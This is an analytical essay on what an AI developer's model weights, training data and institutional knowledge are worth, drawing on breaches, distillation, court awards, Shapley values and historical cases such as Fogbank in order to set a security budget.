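Serving those heavy users is still expensive. OpenAI spent $4 billion on serving users over four months, eight times what it spent on final training runs in all of 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies to Ord that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so quickly. But much of that fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computing, so a thief with the old weights benefits less. According to Epoch AI, chips provide about 49% more computing per dollar each year. After a year, that would cut the cost of running the stolen model by a third, while the cheapest way to get the same performance would cost 92% less. Better software for running models would narrow the difference, but within a year the thief might well do better to buy a newer model.

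### Thieves who do not want money

A common reply to Banerjee's argument about prices is that state attackers do not seek profit. Banerjee accepts this and lists other motives, such as surveillance and weapons development. For these attackers, *B* in the formula is whatever the state would pay to achieve its aim, and undercutting the thief's prices has no effect. Ord's point about running costs still applies, because the state has to run the model on chips that it could use for something else.

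Nevo also cites the thief's motive in replying to the claim that stolen weights soon lose their value. An outdated model is less useful to a country competing for economic growth, but someone who wants to do one terrible thing can still use a model that helps with it, even if the developer releases a better one a few months later.

*B* may be highest if the model can speed up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee imagines a company with an unreleased model that makes its researchers five times as productive. A rival laboratory that stole this model and got the same speed-up would do 30 months' research in six months. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experiments also need chips, and running the stolen model would use some of them. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change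 within a few years.

Such a thief would take no customers at first, so the developer might see no loss in its accounts for months. The loss would come later, when the rival's next model arrived early, and an estimate based only on the current model's exclusivity would miss it. If the theft also shortened the lead of the developer's next two models from six months to three, and each had the same value, the total loss would be $900 million instead of $300 million.

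A developer can also lose more from a theft than the thief gains. Banerjee mentions activists who might publish stolen weights because they believe in open software. They would earn nothing and would not have to run the model, but they could cost the developer the whole $600 million.

### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can get part of a model's value without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, they collect a large number of the model's answers and train their own model to give similar ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, and says one of them, MiniMax, collected more than 13 million exchanges.

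Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance several-fold, but describes the evidence as patchy. Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller than the original. A model with 32 billion parameters (weights) that was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually requires a lot of trial and error in addition to distillation.

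Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, considers the objection that weights need no protection if others can distil them. Brundage answers that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation and that in some cases an attacker will still want the weights themselves, but accepts that some weights may not be worth protecting. The rapid progress of open models does not settle how much distillation matters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, came third on one leading index, behind two American models (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes this mainly to Moonshot's own work, with distillation making a relatively small contribution at most.

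Distillation lowers the value of stealing a released model in two ways. First, it gives the thief a cheaper alternative. If it cut the cost of an equally good model from $500 million to $125 million, *F* would fall by $375 million. Second, it shortens the developer's lead whether or not anybody steals the weights. If rivals used it to catch up in four months instead of six, exclusivity would be worth $400 million instead of $600 million, and a theft could take away at most that $400 million. The developer could gain the other $200 million by preventing distillation, for example by closing accounts that collect answers in bulk.

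None of this applies before release, because rivals can't query a model that only the developer's staff can use. Keeping a model internal therefore protects it from distillation but makes its weights a more attractive target.

### What a court would award

If the developer can identify the thief, it may be able to sue for theft of a trade secret. Under the main American federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust enrichment of the thief that the loss does not already include, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add a penalty of up to twice those damages.

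Suppose a rival stole the weights in the example on release day, ended the developer's lead and made a profit of $150 million.

| Measure | What it counts | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | What the developer would have earned without the theft | $600 million |
| Unjust enrichment | What the thief earned from the weights | $150 million |
| Avoided cost | What the thief would have spent on developing an equal model | $500 million, or far more with research |
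| Reasonable royalty | What the two sides would have agreed for a licence | No price suits both |

The developer cannot simply add the first two. If the rival earned its $150 million from customers who would otherwise have paid the developer, the $600 million already includes that money.

The costs a thief avoids are a form of unjust enrichment, and they can include research. The developer leaves research out of its own loss from destruction because it still has the knowledge, but a thief starting from nothing would have had to run the experiments too. If final training runs take about a tenth of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a $500 million run implies about $5 billion of spending on research computing. That figure would overstate what the thief saved, because the research also served other models and a rival can often learn from public work which methods succeed.

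American appeals courts have differed on when the owner of a trade secret can recover the development costs that a defendant avoided by taking it. In 2020, one upheld a $140 million award to Epic Systems, a medical software company, for the costs Tata Consultancy Services had avoided. In 2023, another threw out an award of about $285 million to the software company TriZetto for costs its competitor Syntel had avoided. The second court reasoned that TriZetto's secrets had kept their value, that it had suffered no loss beyond its lost profits, and that a court order already barred Syntel from using the secrets. A developer whose weights stayed secret after the theft might face the same objection.

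To set a royalty, the court must imagine a negotiation between the two sides before the theft. The developer would not sell a licence for less than the $600 million it expected to lose, and a rival that expected to make $150 million would not pay more than $150 million. The court would have to choose a figure that at least one of them would have refused. If the rival had expected to make $900 million, both would have accepted any price between $600 million and $900 million.

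The thief's conduct can also affect how a stolen secret is valued. In University Computing v. Lykes-Youngstown (1974), an appeals court held that the right measure is the secret's value to its owner when the thief has destroyed that value, for instance by publishing the secret. For published weights, this suggests measuring the developer's lost profit.

A possible award reduces the developer's loss only by the amount it can expect to collect. If a theft causes a $600 million loss and the developer has a 10% chance of recovering that amount, its expected loss is $540 million before legal costs. The chance is close to zero if a foreign state took the weights or the thief has no money. The law protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep their information secret, so a developer that spends too little on security may lose its right to sue.

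## What training data is worth

A finished model runs without its training data, so a developer that loses the data after training can keep selling the model. The loss affects later models and any attempt to retrain the current one. The developer loses either the profit the data would have added to those models or the cost of getting equivalent data, including the cost of any delay, whichever is smaller.

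### Which data a developer could get back

| Kind of data | How to get it back | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Collect it again from websites and public archives | Pages that have vanished or now block collection |
| Licensed collections | Ask the seller for another copy | Usually nothing, unless the licence has ended |
| Commissioned expert work | Pay experts to do it again | Several months |
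| User interactions | Wait for users to produce more | Reactions to models that no longer run |
| Records of a moment that has passed | Find somebody else who kept a copy | Everything, if nobody did |

Public text is becoming harder to replace. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) note in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that more and more websites ask AI companies not to collect their text, though companies reportedly often ignore the request. Few web pages name their author in machine-readable form, so a developer that wanted a copy of a vanished page would rarely know whom to ask.

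Expert work has something close to a market price. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to write training examples and judge models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models. Roughly two thirds of the revenue goes to the experts. A developer that lost a $20 million set of examples could order it again, perhaps for less, since it would know which examples had been useless. It might also prefer to buy different examples, because its newest model makes different mistakes.

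A lost archive of user interactions refills as people keep using the model. At ten million conversations a day, replacing a billion would take 100 days. The new archive would be just as good for finding out what people want now, though not for studying older models.

Text collected since about 2023 includes some chatbot output, and filters that try to remove it make mistakes, so newer text can't fully replace human text from before AI output spread. But the older text isn't scarce yet. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, has been saving web pages since 2008, and a developer that lost its copy could download them again. Only the old text that nobody else saved is irreplaceable, and a developer should identify it before paying to protect the whole collection.

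### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of replacing training data by paying people to write it from scratch. They compared this estimate for each model's dataset with the cost of training the model, which covers hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The comparison included 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

They counted words and ignored quality. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, so a 70,000-word novel would take 1.6 days of non-stop typing and cost $150.

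Even at these rates, the data would have cost more than the training for every model in the study, typically 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Because the method ignores the quality of the data, a high ratio may simply mean that the developer used a lot of text or trained cheaply. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. Of ten organisations that had recently trained large models, eight would have had to spend over a tenth of their annual revenue to pay for the text, including three that would have had to spend more than their entire revenue.

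Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures to show that developers owe writers a great deal even on the least generous assumptions. At their rates, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, almost 400 times as much.

The estimate, however, is usually far too high as a replacement cost. The cost of rewriting ordinary text is the most a developer would ever have to pay to replace it, and Kandpal and Raffel give a low estimate of that cost. Even so, most text is much cheaper to recover. At a fifth of a cent per word, ten trillion words would cost about $21 billion to write. If the developer could collect and filter them again for $10 million, rewriting would cost about 2,000 times as much. The developer also doesn't need the same number of words. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models trained on the same data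 four times lost little quality. A developer that had lost half its general text could therefore train on the other half twice, provided that the surviving half covered the same subjects.

The cost of writing the data is also a poor guide to how much they earn. By this method, a physics textbook is worth the same as an equally long collection of spam. If nobody had a copy of the ten trillion words, and they would bring the developer $5 billion in future profit, the developer would lose that profit rather than spend $21 billion to have them rewritten.

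Kandpal and Raffel discuss an objection to their view that developers should pay writers. If a software engineer uses a blog post to speed up an employer's products and gets a raise, few people would say that the engineer owes the blogger money. The post might have cost $4 to write at Kandpal and Raffel's rates and been worth thousands of dollars to the engineer, but neither figure determines whether the blogger deserves a share.

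### Four prices for the same books

In July 2026, a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. For comparison, the publisher HarperCollins reportedly agreed in 2024 to license some of its non-fiction to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a book. The table applies four prices to the books in the settlement, assuming that a developer can buy and scan a printed copy for $20.

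| Basis | Per book | All 482,000 books | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning a copy | $20 | $10 million | The cost of getting the text again |
| Kandpal and Raffel's rates | $150 | $72 million | The least it would cost to have that many words written |
| The settlement | $3,000 | $1.5 billion | The cost of ending a lawsuit |
| A licence like HarperCollins' | $5,000 | $2.4 billion | A bargain over permission to use the text |

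The settlement reflects how Anthropic got the books rather than how much they helped its models. William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring them from pirate websites was not. American law lets courts award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic might have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion if it had lost at trial. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small, but the judge who approved it rejected their arguments, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The payment didn't buy Anthropic the data, because the company also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

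A licence price comes closer to the value of data, but it still depends on bargaining. Suppose a publisher's archive would add $80 million to a developer's profit, the developer could get an equally useful archive elsewhere for $30 million, and the publisher would lose $5 million in subscriptions by licensing its own. Any price between $5 million and $30 million would benefit both sides. If they split the difference, the developer pays $17.5 million, much less than the $80 million the archive adds to its profit.

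Many licences also cover more than existing text. Google reportedly pays Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for access that includes new posts as they appear. Losing its copy of the existing posts would harm Google much less than that price suggests, because Reddit could supply them again.

A developer deciding whether to keep a backup of these books should therefore use the first row. The other rows matter when it decides whether to acquire the books, and on what terms.

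### What each source contributes

None of these prices shows how much a particular source improves a model. Researchers try to measure this by comparing models trained with and without it. Let *v*(*S*) be the score of a model trained on a set of sources *S*, and let *N* be the set of all *n* sources. The leave-one-out test gives source *i* the value

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, considers every possible set of the other sources:

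φ*i* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × ( *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) )

The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of sources in the set. In effect, the developer goes through every possible order of adding the sources one at a time, records how much the score rises when *i* is added, and takes the average. The values add up to the total gain from all the sources.

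Suppose a model scores 80 when trained on either or both of two data sources, and 60 when trained on neither. Removing one source leaves the score at 80, so the leave-one-out test gives each a value of 0, even though removing both lowers the score by 20 points. Under the Shapley formula, the source added first raises the score by 20 points and the second adds nothing. Each source comes first in half the possible orders, so each gets a value of 10.

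The table compares these interchangeable sources with two other pairs.

| Pair of sources | Score with neither, one, both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Cost of losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 60, 80, 80 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Unrelated | 60, 70, 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Useful only together | 60, 60, 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The Shapley value is 10 in every case, although losing one source removes no points in the first case and all 20 in the last. It was designed to divide a total and may be a fair basis for paying the sources' owners. It is a poor guide to how much to protect each source, because it averages over situations that the developer isn't in. The leave-one-out test correctly measures the loss if exactly one source disappears, but it doesn't measure the loss if both do.

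To set a budget, the developer needs to know the chance of each combination of losses. Suppose each point of the score is worth $10 million and each interchangeable source has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed. The developer loses $200 million only if both are destroyed, so the expected loss is $2 million. Cutting one source's risk to 1% reduces that by $1.8 million, and then doing the same for the other reduces it by another $180,000. A developer that relied on Shapley values would pay up to $9 million per source for the same cut in risk, and one that relied on the leave-one-out test would pay nothing.

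So the developer should usually protect one of the two well, and can choose whichever is cheaper to protect. If the costs are equal, it should choose the one that is already safer. With risks of 2% and 20%, reducing the safer source's risk by one percentage point saves $400,000, while the same reduction for the other saves only $40,000. This is because protecting one source helps only if the other is lost, and the riskier source is lost more often. As with backups, the developer should also keep the sources apart. If both were on one server with a 10% chance of destruction, the expected loss would be $20 million instead of $2 million.

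This advice reverses for theft, because a thief needs only one of the sources, just as a thief needs only one backup copy. If each source has a 10% chance of being stolen, securing one to 1% lowers the chance that a thief gets at least one by 8.1 percentage points, and securing the second to 1% lowers it by another 8.9 points.

### Measuring contributions at scale

With 20 sources, the leave-one-out test requires 21 training runs, one on all the data and one with each source removed in turn. The exact Shapley formula requires a run for every possible combination of sources, which is more than a million. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by randomly sampling the orders in which sources are added, but even a hundred runs of a large model would be far too expensive.

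Researchers need shortcuts to value individual documents. Kandpal and Raffel explain that a document's value to a language model usually means how much less likely a given answer would become if the developer had trained the model without that document. Most methods estimate this without retraining, using the finished model or copies saved during training. One common approach compares how the document changed the model's weights with how the weights would have to change to make the answer more likely. The more closely the two changes match, the more credit the document gets. Other methods adapt the Shapley formula, following a 2019 paper by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou.

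Kandpal and Raffel judged in 2025 that many of these methods were still impractical for large language models. Methods that only compare the wording of documents with the model's answers need less computation, but are probably too inaccurate to decide who gets paid. Jiachen Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 how to estimate Shapley values during a single training run, by adding up how much each example improves the model at each step. This takes far less computation, but it only measures contributions to the run that took place. To value a data source that might be destroyed, a developer needs to know what the model would have learned from the remaining data without it, and this method cannot estimate that.

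To decide how much to protect its data, the developer can value each group of data that it might lose together, such as everything on one storage system, which is easier than valuing every document. With five such systems, it could train six small models, one on all the data and five that each leave out one system's data, and compare their scores. Small models may not show the same differences as large ones, and repeated runs vary by chance, so this comparison would reveal a 20-point loss more reliably than a one-point loss.

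### The breach at Mercor

Comparing models with and without a dataset also leaves out the value of the knowledge needed to create it. In March 2026, hackers called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to this attack and said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

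What the thieves took is less certain. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were also unconfirmed. The group did publish samples that appeared to include internal messages and support tickets, which might contain customers' instructions to the experts.

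According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the main worry for AI developers was that the thieves might have learned how the developers select data, instruct experts to label it and train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause and said Meta was also investigating. 茄子 wrote in July that Meta had still not resumed work.

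A made-up example shows why the selection criteria can be worth more than the data. A developer tries ten kinds of expert data at $20 million each and finds that only two improve its model. Stealing those two datasets would save a rival $40 million. If the rival stole only a note listing the two kinds that worked, it would save $160 million, because it would still have to buy those two but could skip the other eight. The note may also help with the next model, when the datasets are out of date. A developer that protects files according to their size, or what it paid for their contents, would barely protect the note.

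Mercor's valuation and revenue do not measure how much its customers lost in the breach. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at twice as much in November 2026 as in October 2025, before the breach, and that its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. The investors were buying a share of Mercor's future profits. If a rival learned Meta's methods from the stolen files, Meta would bear the loss, which would affect Mercor only through lost business or lawsuits. At least seven class actions followed the breach, but the complaints PYMNTS describes concern the personal data of Mercor's contractors, not customers' training methods. Mercor disputes the claims.

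Suppliers may spend less on security than their customers would like, because they do not bear all of their customers' losses. Developers that share a supplier also risk exposing their methods to one another. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, which already works for OpenAI and Anthropic, hopes to sell to Chinese developers as well. Some know-how could spread without theft. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive presents it as an advantage that what the company learns from AI laboratories improves its work for other businesses, and vice versa.

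A developer can limit what a data supplier could leak by not sharing its experimental results. The supplier has to know what the experts should write. If it provides ten datasets, though, it doesn't need to know which ones worked. But when the developer orders more of only two, the supplier can guess that those two worked.

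## What institutional knowledge is worth

Institutional knowledge includes an organisation's routines and skills as well as its notes and records. A developer can copy the records to a second site, but it can't copy its staff's skill in using them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, call this skill tacit knowledge, which is held by people rather than recorded in words, equations or diagrams. Most people can ride a bicycle, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger ride one.

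An organisation loses a skill when the people who have it retire, change jobs or stop practising. That loss is a form of destruction, whereas espionage and hiring by rivals are more like theft by copying.

### How fast a factory forgets

Aircraft makers have known since the 1930s that each plane takes less work than the one before. The usual rule was that labour per plane falls by 20% each time total output doubles. Benkard tested this rule in *Learning and Forgetting*, using Lockheed's records of labour hours for each L-1011, an airliner the company built between 1970 and 1984.

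The first 112 planes fitted the usual pattern. Number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours started to rise, although Lockheed was still gaining experience in the ordinary sense. Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when it fell, Lockheed laid off workers whom it often couldn't get back. Benkard therefore let experience fade:

Experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

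Hours per plane = *A* × experience^(−0.63)

Here *A* is a constant. Doubling experience cuts the hours by about 35%. But only 61% of experience remains after a year, so each plane would take 36% more labour after a year without production. If a factory keeps building two planes a month, its experience levels off at the equivalent of 50 planes.

Lockheed could lose know-how even when its workers stayed with the company. Under its union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs as they came up, and one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Experience also carried over poorly to new products. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of it applied to a shortened version of the same plane, so the first shortened plane took about 25% more labour than the standard model would have.

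The size of the effect is in dispute. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists for a rival manufacturer. They found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. When they also accounted for shortages of parts and labour, forgetting explained much less of the rise in Lockheed's costs. But they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Strikes are also a mild test, since managers keep the line going and the workers come back. So 39% a year is probably too high even for aircraft, and there is little reason to apply it to AI research, where people rarely repeat the same task hundreds of times.

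### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it until 1989 and then dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish old warheads and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by congressional auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

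The agency knew this was a risk. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot facility and consider a substitute material. But it dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". It also interrupted the pilot work to pay for other programmes, and the new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, the final batches turned out to be faulty, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year.

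GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing a substitute after all. The largest share, $24 million, went to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby during the delay and maintaining its technicians' skills.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe. It blamed the difficulty of starting any complex process from nothing, which the retirements had made worse. The agency has a point about the plant, but that doesn't mean the recipe was complete. Engineers eventually traced the fault to an impurity. The old purification process had left some of it in the material, and nobody had realised that a later step depended on it. The new process removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse.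 Better records would not have mentioned the impurity, because the original staff didn't know that it mattered.

Suppose that in 1989 the agency saw an even chance of needing Fogbank again in 18 years, and that keeping a few specialists in practice would have avoided the whole $69 million. At 5% interest, the agency could have justified spending about $1.2 million a year to preserve the skill. That might have paid for a small team, but not for a working plant.

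### Stolen bomb designs

The history of nuclear weapons also shows the limits of what a thief can learn from documents alone. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study with Spinardi, draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

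Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it, and in 1945 the leaders of the Soviet project decided to build a copy. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The project's chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that they had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

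This evidence has weaknesses. Some of the designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. The Soviet Union also had to create an entire nuclear industry, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal help from earlier programmes. MacKenzie accepts that this counts against the strongest version of the argument.

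Even so, the documents saved the Soviet team some work. It knew the design worked, so it could pursue fewer alternatives at once than the Americans had. A rival AI developer with stolen notes could likewise skip some experiments, but its engineers would still have to learn to make the method work on their own machines. They would probably learn faster than the Soviet team did, because they already do similar work and could fill gaps in the notes.

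### Relearning and lost output

A developer can value a skill by estimating what it would cost to learn again. Suppose the team in charge of its largest training runs leaves. The new team has to repeat $50 million of experiments, and the next model comes out two months late. If each month of delay costs $200 million in profit, as in the earlier example about model weights, the loss is $450 million. As with weights, the loss can't exceed what the skill would have earned.

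For a single person, it is often easier to estimate the output lost until a successor is equally good. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a month on computing for training, and one engineer is unusually good at spotting faults. Without this engineer, 5% of the computing goes to waste at first, and the gap closes evenly over six months. The loss is

½ × 6 × 5% × 400 = $60 million

Recruiting a replacement would cost a tiny fraction of this. The estimate for wasted computing may already include repeated experiments, so the developer should check for overlap before adding the two estimates. It can test its guess of 5% by watching what goes wrong when the engineer takes a month's holiday. Like a strike, a holiday is a mild test, because colleagues can postpone the hardest problems until the engineer returns.

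### What rivals pay

Rivals' pay offers are the closest thing to a market price for institutional knowledge, and some since 2025 have been very large. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch a package worth up to $1.5 billion, assuming the largest possible bonuses and a strong share price. Tulloch refused, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta.

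Other figures are less certain. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟钧渤, 2026) cites reports of up to $300 million over four years for top researchers, and of average stock pay of about $1.5 million at OpenAI. Meta also reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value created. It also reports that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

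These prices cover much more than secrets. A company that hires a researcher is mainly buying years of future work. It may also be paying to keep that person away from a competitor, so its bid may depend on what it would lose if a rival made the hire. Suppose a researcher would add $30 million to a company's profit by joining it, but would reduce that profit by $20 million by joining a rival. The company should be willing to bid up to $50 million, even if the researcher knows no secrets.

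A developer could estimate the value of inside knowledge by comparing offers to equally able people who do and don't have it. If a rival would pay $60 million for a researcher from a leading laboratory and $45 million for one who had spent the last two years at a university, inside knowledge accounts for at most $15 million. Some of that would pay for recent practice with large models, a skill that employees can lawfully take with them, unlike trade secrets. The $15 million is also what the rival expects to gain, and the old employer's loss may be larger or smaller.

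Secrets also lose value when researchers change employers often. According to a count cited by 宁明亮Seerning, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Luke Metz went from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI and then to Meta, all in 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) covers the latest move. If a method will probably reach rivals within six months through ordinary hiring, preventing its theft protects at most six months of advantage.

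### The breach at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, citing the New York Times, says the hacker took details about the design of the company's products, but apparently no algorithms, training data or results. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no government links. The company had not confirmed the breach when ITPro wrote about it.

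OpenAI's reasons help establish who was likely to be harmed, but not what the discussions were worth. A lone hacker without a large computing budget could do little with hints about training, but a rival laboratory might save a lot of money. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs. A rival with a similar budget that could skip 2% of its experiments would save about $90 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, worried that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily.

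Staff forums hold institutional knowledge that might never appear in a formal report, such as why something failed or which results people distrust. That makes old discussions useful to both new colleagues and thieves. A company that deletes its messages after three months limits what an intruder can read, but its staff also lose that knowledge sooner.

### Writing it down

The same conflict affects most ways of protecting institutional knowledge.

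| Measure | Effect on forgetting | Effect on the spread to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Written records | Successors learn faster, except about things nobody knew mattered | A thief can copy years of experience in minutes |
| Overlapping roles | One departure no longer removes a skill | More people could take it elsewhere |
| Retention pay | Fewer people leave | Fewer people leave, unless rivals raise their offers |
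| Access limits | Fewer colleagues can take over | Each intruder or departing employee knows less |

If good notes let a successor catch up in three months instead of six, the loss from the engineer's departure falls from $60 million to $30 million. With a 15% chance each year that the engineer leaves, the notes save an average of $4.5 million a year. But if there is also a 2% chance each year that a thief copies them for a rival, the notes are worth writing only if the theft would cost the developer less than $225 million, leaving aside the time it takes to write them.

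Training a second engineer backs up the first one's knowledge without creating a file that someone could steal. If each has an independent 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 2.25%. But colleagues often leave together, which makes the real chance higher. 钟钧渤 reports that Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI within two weeks, and that OpenAI's chief research officer compared it to a burglary.

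Retention pay is expensive because most of it goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a developer pays each of 100 researchers an extra $1 million a year, and the number who leave falls from 15 to 10. The developer spends $100 million to prevent five departures, which makes sense only if each would have cost more than $20 million. Pay may also be less effective at keeping people who came for the pay. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission.

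Weapons laboratories have long had to both preserve knowledge and keep it secret. In a magazine issue about knowledge, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its research archive, its classification and cybersecurity teams, and new ways of training staff. An AI developer could copy part of this by having people write up sensitive work while they still remember it, then keeping the account offline and open to only a few colleagues. It could relax those limits once rivals had caught up, which may take only months. A record of a failed experiment can stay useful for much longer, because it can save colleagues from repeating the experiment years later.

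## Setting a protection budget at an AI developer

To decide which protective measures to buy, a developer needs to know roughly what its weights, data and know-how are worth, how likely each loss is, and how much each measure would lower that likelihood. Most of these numbers will be guesses, so the developer should find out which ones could change its decision.

### Six steps

A developer could go through these steps once a year, and again whenever it trains a much more capable model.

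1. List the assets and the ways to lose each one. Destruction, copying and silent alteration need separate entries. The list should include checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a checkpoint is both a way to recover a long training run and a portable copy of the model.
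2. Estimate a range for the yearly chance of each loss, and another for what the loss would cost the developer.
3. Choose the measure of value. The ransom *R* will do if the directors are risk-neutral or the loss is small compared with what the company owns. Otherwise they should use the protection value *V*.
4. Add the harm that the loss would do to other people, unless the directors have already counted it.
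5. Multiply the total by the cut in probability that each measure would bring. Compare the result with the measure's full yearly cost, including any work it slows down.
6. Change the uncertain inputs one at a time and see whether the decision changes.

The benefit of each measure depends on which others are in place, so the developer can't value each one separately and add up the results. Suppose a theft would do $13 billion of harm in total, the yearly chance of theft is 4%, and two measures would each halve whatever risk remains. The first measure adopted reduces the expected loss by $260 million a year, and the second by only another $130 million.

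The opposite happens when a thief can choose between two ways in. Closing only one might lower the chance of theft to just 3.5%, because the thief would use the other, while closing both might lower it to 1%. If each costs $100 million a year to close, closing only one isn't worthwhile because it would save $65 million. Closing both would cost $200 million and save $390 million. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

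The same figures can guide decisions in an emergency. If halting a cluster of chips for a day wastes $20 million of computing, the developer should halt it when the chance that this will stop a theft is more than 1 in 650. A developer that counted only its own $3 billion loss would halt the cluster only if the chance were more than 1 in 150.

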